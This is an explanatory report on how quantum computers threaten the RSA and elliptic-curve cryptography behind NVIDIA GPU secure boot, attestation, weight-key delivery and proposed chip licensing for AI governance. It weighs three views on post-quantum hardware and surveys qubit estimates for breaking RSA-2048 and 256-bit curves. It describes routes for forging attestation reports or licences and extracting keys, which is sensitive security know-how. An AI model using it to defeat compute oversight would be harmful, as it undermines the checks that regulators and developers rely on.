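# Quantum threats to the cryptography behind chip attestation and AI security

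## How AI chips and models depend on public-key cryptography

Public-key cryptography gives each party a pair of matching keys, one to publish and one to keep secret. Chip makers build it into AI accelerators, the processors used to train and run large AI models, so that others can verify a chip's identity and the firmware it runs. Model developers use it to sign the files they release and to deliver the keys that decrypt model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Most of these uses rely on RSA or elliptic curves, and a large enough quantum computer could break both. Replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, exist, but specialists disagree about how urgently AI hardware needs them. The urgency depends a good deal on where the vulnerable algorithms sit in a chip and what each of them protects.

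### The building blocks

In symmetric cryptography, both sides hold the same secret key. The standard cipher, AES, uses keys of 128 to 256 bits and runs fast enough in hardware to encrypt whole model files or the traffic between two processors. AES does not include a way to share the key, so the two sides must first do that by some other means.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-384, the one NVIDIA uses most in its chips, produces a fingerprint of 384 bits, or 48 bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-384 fingerprint, so the fingerprint can stand in for a large file.

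A digital signature is data that the holder of a private key computes from a message, usually from its hash, and that anyone can check with the public key. A valid signature shows who issued the message and that nobody has altered it since. RSA signatures are safe only as long as nobody can factor the product of two very large primes. ECDSA, the elliptic-curve scheme, uses a publicly known point G on a curve. The private key is a number d, and the public key is the point dG. An ordinary computer can quickly compute dG from d but cannot feasibly recover d from dG.

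Key establishment lets two parties agree on a shared secret over a line that others can tap. On an elliptic curve, one party picks a secret number a and sends aG, the other picks b and sends bG, and each can then compute abG. An eavesdropper sees aG and bG but cannot compute abG without recovering a or b.

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organisation. The signer's key may have its own certificate from a higher authority, and so on up to a root key that the checker already trusts.

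Symmetric cryptography can also authenticate firmware. NVIDIA reports in its technical introduction to confidential computing on the H100 that its data-centre processors have used AES for this since the Volta generation. But anyone who can check a symmetric authentication code can also produce one, so an outsider could check a chip only by holding the chip's secret. Because signatures can be checked without that secret, they allow remote attestation, in which a chip sends a signed report of its identity and software to someone elsewhere.

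### From power-on to a checked report

NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper-generation graphics processor (GPU), is the best documented case. It was the first GPU with confidential computing, a mode that processes data inside a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator cannot read. This mode also requires a confidential virtual machine, a similarly protected area on an Intel or AMD central processor. NVIDIA has published only part of the design. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of the rest by intercepting messages between the driver and the chip and comparing them with NVIDIA's patents.

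When the H100 powers on, a small processor inside it, the Foundation Security Processor, starts from boot ROM, which is code that nobody can change after manufacture. The Linux kernel document *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* identifies this processor as the GPU's internal root of trust, the part on which all later checks depend. Some boards also have an external security chip that starts even earlier. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, this chip and the boot ROM each authenticate the security processor's firmware before it runs.

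The driver then sends the security processor a message containing the next piece of firmware's address in memory, a SHA-384 hash, a 3,072-bit RSA public key and an RSA signature of the same length. The processor checks the signature and, if it is valid, lets the firmware run. That firmware authenticates and loads the GPU's main control software. Engineers call the whole sequence secure boot.

The public key arrives in the same message as the signature, so an attacker could send their own key with a matching signature. The check is useful only if the chip also holds a fixed reference to compare the key with. Chip designers commonly store a hash of the maker's public key, either in the boot ROM or in fuses, a kind of memory that the factory can write once and nobody can rewrite. The kernel documentation does not specify where the H100 stores this reference. Wherever it is, it ties the chip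 to one signing key, and usually to one signature algorithm.

The H100's firmware signatures use RSA, although nearly everything else in its attestation uses elliptic curves. The kernel documentation gives RSA for the newer Blackwell generation too, but the firmware files vary. Tabi (2026), in a message to the Linux kernel mailing list about extracting these signatures, listed their actual lengths. The Hopper chip has a signature and a public key of 384 bytes each, or 3,072 bits, which fits RSA, and the Blackwell part gb10b has the same lengths. The Blackwell chip gb100 has a 96-byte signature and a 97-byte key, though Tabi put question marks after the 97. So do gb202 and gr100, the last of which appears from its name to belong to the later Rubin generation. These lengths match ECDSA on the 384-bit curve, where a signature consists of two 48-byte numbers and an uncompressed public key consists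 of two 48-byte coordinates plus one byte to mark the format. If that reading is right, NVIDIA has moved much of its newer firmware from RSA to elliptic curves, which saves space but gives no protection against a quantum computer.

As the firmware loads, the GPU measures each component by hashing it and storing the hash in registers that later code can extend but not overwrite. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a different private key into the fuses of each H100 and lists its type as ECC-384, a 384-bit elliptic-curve key. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU combines its fused secret with the firmware measurements to derive another key pair, the attestation key. Altered firmware would therefore yield a different attestation key. The fused device key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which signs the attestation reports.

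The GPU and the confidential virtual machine also need a private line, because the operator of the host machine can watch the connection between them. They set it up with an industry protocol for authenticating hardware, the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), before the GPU's main control software starts. Later boot commands already travel encrypted, as a reply in the forum thread *Why SPDM session must be established before GSP-RM boots* points out. For the algorithms there is a first-hand source in the driver code. In NVIDIA's *SPDM Object Module*, a file with copyright dates of 2022 to 2024, the programmers hardcoded what a comment calls the only supported configuration:

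- ECDSA on the 384-bit curve P-384 for signatures
- SHA-384 for hashes
- key establishment on the same curve, under its other name secp384r1
- AES-256 in a mode called GCM, which both encrypts data and detects tampering

The elliptic-curve exchange happens once per session, and both sides derive every symmetric key they will use from the secret it produces. Gu and colleagues' table of these keys for the H100 adds up to 44, with separate keys for commands, memory transfers, fault messages and each direction of each copying engine. AES then does all the bulk encryption. An eavesdropper who recorded the opening exchange and could later solve the elliptic-curve problem would not have to attack AES, because all 44 keys are derived from that one secret.

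The next component is the verifier, a program that runs inside the confidential virtual machine or as a remote service. According to an outline on NVIDIA's developer forum, the exchange begins with a nonce, a random number that ties the report to one request and prevents anyone from reusing an old report. Before it trusts the report, the verifier collects a chain of five certificates. Two come from the GPU itself, one for the attestation key and one for the fused device key. The other three come with the driver: a provisioner certificate, a certificate for the chip model, and NVIDIA's root certificate. Gu and colleagues note that the verifier replaces the root certificate it receives with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false root and a matching false chain. The verifier then checks the signatures up to the root and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has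 revoked any certificate in the chain.

The verifier asks for the report only after that. NVIDIA's verifier documentation describes the report as a standard SPDM measurement message with a signature. It holds 64 records, each with the hash of a firmware component or a setting. The verifier checks the signature with the attestation key and compares the hashes with a list of correct values that NVIDIA publishes for each driver and firmware release. NVIDIA signs these lists under a separate certificate chain, which the verifier also checks. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists, among other results, whether the firmware identity in the certificate matches the one in the report. If everything agrees, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state and start work.

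The driver does not repeat all of these checks. Its function for checking the certificate chain during the SPDM handshake always returns "true", and according to a comment in the code, the verifier is responsible for that check. A customer's assurance that the chip is genuine therefore depends on running the verifier and on the signatures it checks.

Apart from the firmware check, the H100 uses ECDSA on the 384-bit curve, as expected. NVIDIA seems to have adopted it more widely, since its attestation guide for network switch systems also lists ECDSA P-384 with SHA-384 for the measurements those systems sign.

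The GPU's report covers only the GPU's firmware and settings, not which model is running or what the customer's program does with it. Evidence about the software in the virtual machine has to come from the central processor, which signs a separate report. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the two reports working together on a server with Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs. They found that confidential mode reduced the throughput of well-configured inference by about 1 to 3%, compared with 30 to 40% under standard software settings. Both work for Confidential.ai. They assumed that the system was secure, so their result helps show whether the protection is fast enough to use, but not how strong it is.

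NVIDIA says the memory inside the H100's chip package is not encrypted, because it considers that memory safe from everyday physical attack tools, and that the GPU computes on unencrypted data. Hardware firewalls keep the host out. This contradicts their paper's description of model weights as encrypted in GPU memory, at least for the H100. Weights on a running H100 therefore have no encryption for a quantum computer to break. They are exposed instead through the keys that protect them on their way to the GPU and the signatures an owner relies on when deciding to send them.

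### Updates, model files, licences and weight keys

Firmware updates rely on the same kind of signature as secure boot. NVIDIA ships the GPU's main control software with its drivers, so this code changes often, and the GPU must check each new version before accepting it. On boards with the external security chip, that chip also controls updates to the flash memory that stores firmware. Anyone who could forge the maker's signature could install their own code through an ordinary update.

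Model files need similar protection after they leave the developer. A publisher can hash every file in a release and sign the list of hashes. Users can then detect an altered or swapped weight file before loading it, although the signature does not keep the files secret.

A usage licence is a signed statement that permits a customer to use particular software or a feature, perhaps only until a given date. The product checks the signature with the vendor's public key, which it contains, and will not run without a valid licence. Some proposals for AI governance would put this check inside the chip, so that an accelerator would stop working at full capacity unless an authorised body kept renewing its licence.

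A developer who wants to run a model on someone else's servers can encrypt the weights with AES and then has to share only a 32-byte key securely, whatever the model's size. In a common arrangement, the confidential virtual machine creates a key pair and sends the public key with its attestation evidence. The developer's key server checks the evidence and then encrypts, or "wraps", the AES key so that only the holder of the matching private key can recover it. NVIDIA's confidential computing documentation states the general principle that workloads verify the hardware and its security configuration before they release secrets.

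An attacker could exploit this arrangement in two ways. Someone who recorded the wrapped key could break the public-key encryption around it and decrypt a stolen copy of the weights. An attacker able to forge attestation signatures wouldn't need to break the encryption, because they could send the key server a false report with their own public key and the server would give them the weight key. Forgery therefore threatens confidentiality here, although it is usually considered a threat to integrity.

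### What a quantum computer threatens

A quantum computer calculates with qubits, physical systems that can hold a combination of 0 and 1 and interfere with one another in ways ordinary bits can't. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) compares quantum computers to graphics cards, which are very good at a few particular computations but worse than normal computers at most everyday tasks. Quantum computers would be good at breaking RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, because Shor's algorithm efficiently recovers a private key from its public key. Against AES and hash functions, the best general method, Grover's algorithm, gives a far smaller gain. Noise makes a single physical qubit err too often for a long calculation, so engineers combine many of them into one logical qubit that error correction keeps reliable. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography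 in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) estimates that breaking RSA or elliptic curves would take one thousand to a few thousand logical qubits, and therefore hundreds of thousands to millions of physical ones. Current machines have hundreds to a few thousand physical qubits. A machine capable of breaking RSA or elliptic curves is usually called a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, or CRQC.

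An attacker with a CRQC could compute a device's fused private key from the public key in its certificate, without opening the chip or being near it. That key would let them impersonate one GPU, while NVIDIA's root key would let them issue identities for any number of nonexistent GPUs. Attackers can forge signatures this way only once a CRQC exists, but they can record encrypted traffic now and read it afterwards, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later".

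The table lists the main uses, with NVIDIA's algorithms where the use is specific to its chips.

| Use | Algorithm | What a break would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware checks at start-up and on update | RSA-3072 on the H100; apparently ECDSA P-384 on some newer chips | Forging: the chip accepts altered firmware |
| Attestation report and attestation certificate | ECDSA P-384 with SHA-384 | Forging: an impostor passes as a genuine chip, or a real chip misreports its firmware |
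| Maker's higher certificates and lists of correct firmware hashes | RSA or elliptic-curve signatures | Forging: false chip identities, or bad firmware that passes the comparison |
| Session keys between processor and GPU | Elliptic-curve key establishment on P-384 | Reading: prompts, outputs and weights that cross the link |
| Bulk encryption of traffic | AES-256-GCM | Reading, though a quantum computer helps little |
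| Signed model files | Usually RSA or elliptic-curve signatures | Forging: an altered model passes as the publisher's |
| Usage licences | Usually RSA or elliptic-curve signatures | Forging: use without permission |
| Wrapped key for encrypted weights | Usually RSA or elliptic-curve key establishment | Reading: the model weights |

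## Three views on making AI hardware quantum-resistant

Specialists disagree about whether chip makers should build post-quantum algorithms into the next design, leave them for a later one, or use them only in combination with something else.

Writers on AI governance have said little about making AI hardware quantum-resistant. Their work on chips mostly concerns hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into or around AI chips that let an outside party verify or limit how the chips are used. Within this work, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives quantum attacks the most attention. It proposes chips that stop working without a signed licence, and it lists quantum computing as one way an attacker might produce valid licences.

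In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe a different design, a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that checks how the accelerator is used and signs certificates about it. They write that this processor's public-key cryptography is "ideally quantum secure" and cite zeroRISC's work on secure boot. Their list of 25 design requirements includes compatibility with cooling systems but not quantum resistance.

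*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 mechanisms and mentions quantum computing as a "long-term threat" at the end of a list of attacks taken from Petrie. The analysis that follows sorts adversaries into commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups and nation states, and does not assume that any of them has a quantum computer. The entries on attestation and licensing, which describe fused keys and ECDSA circuits, do not mention quantum computing either.

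None of these authors argues at length for or against post-quantum chips, so each position combines premises from different people, several of whom had other kinds of hardware in mind.

### Build it in now

The US National Security Agency (NSA) is the most prominent holder of this view, although it was addressing the owners and suppliers of national security systems rather than AI companies. The argument for AI chips goes as follows:

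1. An outsider's trust in a chip depends on digital signatures, and a CRQC could forge them.
2. The keys and algorithms in the root of trust are difficult or impossible to change after sale.
3. Chips designed today will still be in use in the 2030s, when a CRQC may exist.
4. Adding a post-quantum verifier to a new design is cheap compared with replacing the hardware later.
5. Chip makers should therefore add one now, without waiting to learn when a CRQC will arrive.

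*Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) makes the first part of this argument for trusted hardware in general. It treats firmware as the most urgent case, because firmware signatures have to protect a device for its whole life. The H100's fused device key is just as permanent. In an advisory of 2 December 2026, quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), the NSA warned that buying unprotected devices could "require costly hardware replacement". The agency also refers to "trust now, exploit later" threats, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*. The phrase presumably means that owners will still trust today's devices after someone learns to forge their signatures.

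The timing premise is often stated as Mosca's inequality, which *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* also cites. If the number of years a system must stay secure plus the number of years it takes to replace exceeds the number of years until a CRQC exists, the owner has started too late.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a hardware change to all leading AI accelerator designs might take one to four years. Drawing on an investigation by the research institute Epoch AI, they allow another 2.7 to 3.9 years from the launch of a new generation until the old one is no longer useful for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Their estimate is for their own security hardware, but a post-quantum root of trust would face much the same delay. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, the unprotected chips would leave frontier use between 2030 and 2034. Petrie and Aarne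 also note that AI development after 2030 may still run on hardware from the data centres planned for 2025 to 2030.

There is less evidence that a verifier would need little chip area. *Design-Space Exploration of Post-Quantum Cryptography Acceleration on an Open-Source RISC-V GPGPU* (2026) describes a post-quantum unit inside Vortex, an open-source graphics processor design, so the integration is at least possible. In simulation, the unit cut a central calculation of lattice-based cryptography from 981,310 cycles to 23,057. That speedup matters much less for a chip that checks a few signatures at start-up than for a server handling thousands of connections. The closest figure for chip area is Petrie's estimate that 10,000 licence-checking circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100, but those circuits use ECDSA.

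A verifier also covers only part of the problem, because secure boot requires the chip to check signatures but attestation requires it to make them. *AMORT-V1* (2026), a paper on attestation for industrial controllers, cites an earlier measurement in which hash-based signing, one of the post-quantum options, took 88 to 99% of the time for each attestation round trip. An AI server has far more computing power than an industrial controller, so the delay may be tolerable there. Still, the low overhead of checking signatures does not show that attestation as a whole would add little overhead.

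### Fix nearer weaknesses first

The second position accepts that a CRQC would break attestation and disputes the order of work:

1. Attackers take the easiest route, which is usually a flaw in the implementation and not in the mathematics.
2. AI chips already have such flaws, and the people with a motive to exploit them often have the chips in their possession.
3. No CRQC exists.
4. AI developers replace their accelerators within a few years, so a later generation can carry the new algorithms.
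5. Effort is limited. Work on PQC takes time from physical security and from getting any hardware-enabled mechanism deployed at all.
6. Chip makers should therefore deal with physical and software weaknesses first.

John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, said in a comment printed by Infosecurity Magazine that attackers "very rarely attack the cryptography itself, even bad cryptography". He advised security chiefs to focus on the methods that AI-assisted attackers already use. In November 2026 the Ethereum Foundation, which like Strand was not talking about AI chips, doubled its protocol security team and called AI a more urgent risk than quantum computing, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026).

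For AI chips, the second premise has the best support. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that governance changes the problem confidential computing was built to solve, because the monitored users could themselves be the attackers. They may have unlimited physical access to the chips and a strong economic or military reason to tamper with them. Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA's confidential computing did not claim to withstand sophisticated physical tampering, and that secure boot does not fully withstand physical attack either. Ansari adds that researchers repeatedly found serious vulnerabilities in Intel's SGX, an earlier protected area for central processors. Researchers have already extracted attestation keys from commercial processors by physical means, and anyone who holds such a key can sign false reports without a quantum computer.

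Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, supports the premise about CRQCs, describing quantum computing as "far from being a reality". But Knodel does not accept the conclusion, and wants organisations to continue moving to PQC.

Even the premise looked less certain in the week that article appeared. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said he had been briefed on something he could not yet describe in full, and suggested that "post-AI" might be a better name for post-quantum standards. He said to assume that RSA and elliptic curves could be vulnerable, according to The Korea Times' *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears* (2026). If somebody has found a much faster attack that runs on ordinary computers, these systems could be at risk even without a CRQC. The NSA and two other US government bodies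 were calmer, saying that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing threaten encryption*.

The premise about replacement relies on the same figure of 2.7 to 3.9 years that supported the case for acting now, which measures how long a chip stays useful for frontier development. A chip too old to train a leading model can still run models for years, and a regulator might still need to know where it is and what it is doing. Leaving PQC to "a later generation" also allows less delay than it seems to, because Petrie and Aarne estimate that the design work alone could take four years.

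The competition for effort is a serious worry, because most of these mechanisms are still proposals. Ansari says that on-chip metering of computation, proof-of-training protocols and hardware off-switches still need research and development, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms and another four years to deploy them widely. Meanwhile, chip manufacturing may spread beyond the few companies through which governments could now require such mechanisms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is somewhat more optimistic, estimating one to three years for chip identities that an adversary cannot easily fake and one to five for tamper-proof chips. Any extra requirement that delayed the first generation would do real harm. However, none of these works estimates how long PQC would delay it, and Petrie and Aarne want quantum-secure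 cryptography and a tamper-proof enclosure in the same device.

Even if physical attack is the easiest way to defeat one chip, it may not be the easiest way to defeat thousands. Ansari judges it economically implausible, even for a nation state, to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. An attacker who used a quantum computer to recover a manufacturer's root key would not have to touch any of them.

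### Do not rest oversight on one family of mathematics

Petrie is the main advocate of this position for AI hardware. Cryptographers make a similar case for computing generally. The steps are:

1. Nobody has proved that any practical public-key method will stay secure, and the post-quantum methods have had less testing than RSA.
2. When an algorithm built into hardware fails, the owner may have to replace the hardware.
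3. Checks that depend on unrelated mathematical problems are unlikely to fail together.
4. Hash-based signatures rely only on a hash function, which a chip needs anyway to measure its firmware.
5. Symmetric keys, pre-shared secrets and physical inspection would still work if every public-key method failed.
6. AI oversight should therefore combine algorithms, prefer hash-based signatures where they are practical, and keep some checks that use no public-key cryptography.

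Most of the doubt concerns lattices, grids of points in many dimensions, which underlie ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US standards for key establishment and signatures. In 2026 Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page reported that an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme then under review for standardization. HAWK would have needed keys twice as large to keep the same security, and its designers withdrew it. On his blog cr.yp.to (2026), the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein argues that no expert would now advocate ideal lattices, an especially regular kind, as a foundation for security. Neither example shows that ML-KEM or ML-DSA is weak, since HAWK and ideal lattices are not the standards themselves, but both show why someone might hesitate to put a single lattice scheme in memory that nobody can rewrite.

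On replacement, Ansari cites the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, which says that cryptography built into hardware lacks crypto-agility, the ability to change algorithms without changing the system. The usual remedy is a hybrid scheme, which combines two algorithms so that an attacker must break both. Schneier on Security's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024) recommended hybrids and agility after reviewers found the error in a claimed quantum attack on lattices. The independent cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's later lattice results in November 2026 also encouraged hybrids built on different mathematics. Both also advised continuing the migration to PQC, so this position gives little support for waiting.

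Petrie's off-switch shows how the mixture could work in a chip. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, each control a piece of essential logic. A block generates a random nonce, and an outside authoriser returns a licence signed for that nonce. The block checks the signature with a public key hardwired into its circuit and, if it is valid, increases a usage allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and when it reaches zero the block stops the logic it controls. The main design uses ECDSA throughout. An attacker who derived the authoriser's private key could license every block that has the matching public key.

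To prevent this, Petrie would give the same chip several kinds of block. Some would check quantum-resistant signatures, and others would share a 256-bit AES key with the authoriser. A third kind would use no cryptography. Instead, the manufacturer would write 10,000 secret bits into each of these blocks and give the authoriser a copy. Each nonce would select 50 positions, and a valid licence would have to contain the bits at those positions.

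Petrie allows for about 100 such licences over five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits. An attacker who had collected them all would know about half of the next 50 bits and have to guess the other 25. That takes around 2^25, or 34 million, attempts, or roughly a year if the block imposes a one-second delay each time. Forging ECDSA licences with a quantum computer would not open these blocks or the AES blocks, and the chip could not work properly without them.

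The alternatives have their own weaknesses. An ECDSA block stores only a public key, but an AES block stores a secret that someone could extract. Petrie proposes giving each block a different secret. Shared secrets are also much better suited to licences than to attestation. Only the chip has to verify a licence, but an outsider has to be able to verify an attestation report, and *AMORT-V1* notes that a shared-key code cannot prove which device produced it. Two rival governments could hardly settle a dispute with such evidence. They could send inspectors, which Ansari considers already feasible, but inspection is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous.

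### What the disagreement depends on

Much of the dispute is about how large a quantum computer an attacker would need and when someone might build one. A date of 2030 would leave chips now in design exposed, while 2045 would give manufacturers several chip generations to add protection.

The views also differ on what a forger gains. A false report from one chip may be worth no more than a key extracted from that chip by hand, but a forged manufacturer's certificate would be worth far more. Another question is whether manufacturers can update chips already sold, because waiting does much less harm if a firmware release can change the algorithms. The last question is whether the replacement algorithms will stay secure. One good post-quantum algorithm is enough if they will, but if they might not, a manufacturer that builds only one into permanent memory could face the same problem again.

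## What it would take to break RSA, elliptic curves and AES

In 1994, Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm for breaking RSA and elliptic curves. An RSA or elliptic-curve public key defines a calculation whose results repeat in a regular pattern, and anyone who learns the pattern can work out the private key. Shor's algorithm finds this pattern instead of trying possible keys one after another. Ordinary computers cannot find the pattern for keys of practical size.

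### Factoring a number

An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes. Shor turned the search for those primes into the search for a period:

1. Choose a random number g that is smaller than N and shares no factor with it.
2. Calculate g, g^2, g^3 and so on, each time keeping only the remainder after division by N (the value "modulo N"). The sequence eventually reaches 1 and then repeats. The number of steps to the first 1 is the period, r.
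3. N must divide g^r − 1. If r is even, this equals (g^(r/2) − 1) × (g^(r/2) + 1).
4. Unless N divides the second bracket, each bracket contains one of the two primes. The greatest common divisor of N and either bracket, which an ordinary computer finds quickly, is then a prime factor.
5. If r is odd, or N does divide the second bracket, start again with another g.

For N = 15, take g = 7. Successive powers of 7 leave remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1 when divided by 15, so the period is 4. Half the period is 2, and 7^2 is 4 modulo 15, so the brackets are 4 − 1 = 3 and 4 + 1 = 5, the factors of 15. The choice g = 14 is unlucky because its period is 2 and its brackets are 13 and 15, which give no factors of 15 other than 1 and 15 itself.

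The second step is hard because the period of a 2,048-bit number can be hundreds of digits long. A quantum computer avoids counting that far. In the example with 15, it could use four qubits to represent every exponent x from 0 to 15 at once and calculate 7^x modulo 15 for all of them in a second set of qubits. Suppose it then measures the second set and gets 4. The first set now holds only the exponents that give 4, which are 2, 6, 10 and 14. These exponents are 4 apart, but measuring the first set would return only one of them, and the next run would probably give a different remainder.

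The machine therefore applies a quantum Fourier transform before it measures. The transform makes the remaining possibilities interfere and cancel everywhere except at multiples of 16/r, which here are 0, 4, 8 and 12. A result of 12 gives the fraction 12/16, or 3/4, and the denominator is the period. A result of 8 gives 1/2, which suggests a period of 2, but 7^2 is not 1, so the user runs the machine again. For larger numbers the peaks fall close to whole numbers rather than exactly on them, and a standard calculation on an ordinary computer recovers r.

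Almost all the work is computing g^x for every x at once. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) describes this as a long series of multiplications, each controlled by one qubit of x.

### The elliptic-curve version

Repeatedly adding the public point G to itself on an elliptic curve produces a cycle of n points. The private key is a number d, and the public key is the point Q = dG. *Brace for impact* (Dallaire-Demers, Doyle and Foo, 2025) describes the quantum attack. The machine prepares two numbers, x and y, each in a superposition of all values from 0 to n − 1, and computes the point xG + yQ, which equals (x + dy)G because Q = dG. Pairs with the same value of x + dy modulo n give the same point, so the pattern now repeats in two dimensions, with a slope that depends on d.

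Fourier transforms on both numbers return a pair u and v for which v = du modulo n, so the attacker can find d by dividing v by u modulo n. Suppose the cycle had 11 points and the machine returned u = 3 and v = 1. Then 3d must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, so d is 4, because 3 × 4 = 12. When n is prime, one successful run is enough unless u is 0, which has a probability of 1 in n. The attacker can confirm the answer by checking that dG equals Q.

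Adding points takes the most computation in Shor's algorithm for elliptic curves. Gu, Ye and colleagues (2025) explain in *Resource analysis of Shor's elliptic curve algorithm with an improved quantum adder* that each addition requires the slope of the line through two points, and therefore a division modulo a large prime. A quantum circuit has to do that division reversibly, without leaving intermediate results behind. For a 256-bit curve, the quantum algorithm needs a few hundred point additions, while Pollard's rho method, the best general attack on an ordinary computer, needs about 2^128.

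### From logical to physical qubits

Most published estimates assume that a physical qubit fails about once in 1,000 operations. Shor's algorithm needs millions or billions of operations in a row, so it has to run on logical qubits.

An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. This doesn't work for qubits, because an unknown quantum state cannot be copied and reading a qubit destroys its superposition. Quantum error correction instead spreads one logical qubit over many physical qubits and repeatedly checks whether small groups of them agree. These checks locate errors without revealing the stored value. They must catch both bit flips, which swap 0 and 1, and phase flips, which change how the 0 and 1 parts combine.

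The best-understood method is the surface code, a square grid in which each check involves at most four neighbouring qubits. Its strength is measured by its distance, the smallest number of physical errors that could change the stored value unnoticed. A grid of distance d has d² qubits for data and d² − 1 for checks. If the physical qubits are good enough, increasing the distance makes logical errors exponentially rarer, while the number of qubits grows only with the square of the distance.

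Arithmetic also requires Toffoli gates, which flip one bit if two others are both 1. The surface code cannot perform them directly, so the machine has to prepare "magic states" in separate areas, called factories, and use them up as it computes. The machine's size depends mostly on the number of logical qubits, and its running time mostly on the number of Toffoli gates.

Gidney shows how this works for a 2,048-bit RSA key. One run takes about 12 hours, with a round of checks every microsecond on fewer than 1,600 logical qubits. That gives about 7 × 10^13 opportunities for a logical error. If each has a probability of 10^-15, a run will finish without an error 93.3% of the time. A distance of 25 achieves this rate and takes 1,352 physical qubits per logical qubit, including some space around each grid. Most of the logical qubits are idle at any moment, so he packs those into a denser code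 that needs only 430:

- 1,280 idle logical qubits × 430 = 550,400
- 131 working logical qubits × 1,352 = 177,112
- factories and workspace, 126 patches × 1,352 = 170,352

The total is 897,864 physical qubits. (Gidney's own formula gives 152 working qubits instead of 131. Correcting this would add about 28,000 physical qubits and still leave the total below a million.) The algorithm needs 9.2 runs on average, so the attack takes 4.96 days, including an allowance for failed runs.

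### The estimates since 2019

Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that 20 million noisy qubits could break an RSA-2048 key in 8 hours. Several companies published much lower estimates in 2026, mostly for their own hardware or designs. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026), from Iceberg Quantum in Sydney, also covers RSA-2048. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), from Google, covers secp256k1, the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses.

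Oratomic is developing machines that use single atoms as qubits. Its analysis, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026), covers both RSA and elliptic curves. IonQ's estimate for trapped ions is in *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days* (Häner, Tripier and colleagues, 2026). *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026), published in October, gives figures for cat qubits, a special type of superconducting qubit. Most of the team is at the French company Alice & Bob.

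| Estimate | Target | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Physical qubits | Run time | Main hardware assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | about 6,190 | about 2.6 billion | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting grid, links between neighbours only, 0.1% errors, 1 µs per round of checks |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | 1,399 | 6.5 billion | 897,864 | 4.96 days | The same |
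| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | RSA-2048 | Adapted from Gidney | Adapted from Gidney | under 100,000 | about 1 month | The same speed and error rate, but longer links |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit curve | 1,200 or 1,450 | 90 or 70 million | under 500,000 | 23 or 18 minutes | Superconducting grid, links between neighbours only, 0.1% errors |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit curve | Existing circuits | Existing circuits | about 10,000 to 26,000 | 3 years to 10 days | Movable atoms, 0.1% errors, 1 ms per round of checks |
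| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | RSA-2048 | Existing circuits | Existing circuits | about 102,000 | 97 days | The same |
| Häner and colleagues, September 2026 | 256-bit curve | about 1,450 | 40 million | 19,397 | 25.7 days | Trapped ions in IonQ's architecture, 63% chance of success |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 1,433 | about 7.3 billion | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits with almost no bit flips, 0.05% phase flips, 1 µs per round |
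| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 256-bit curve | 1,462 | about 58 million | 29,588 | 1 hour | The same |

An attacker can use fewer qubits by running the attack for longer. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *New Quantum Circuits for ECDLP* that breaking a key on a 224-bit curve would take 1.4 minutes with 107 million physical qubits, or 14.3 hours with 670,000. A forger could spend months breaking a chip maker's root key, because it may stay in use for years. Speed matters more to someone reading recorded traffic, who has to repeat the attack for each session that used a fresh key exchange.

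### Where the savings came from

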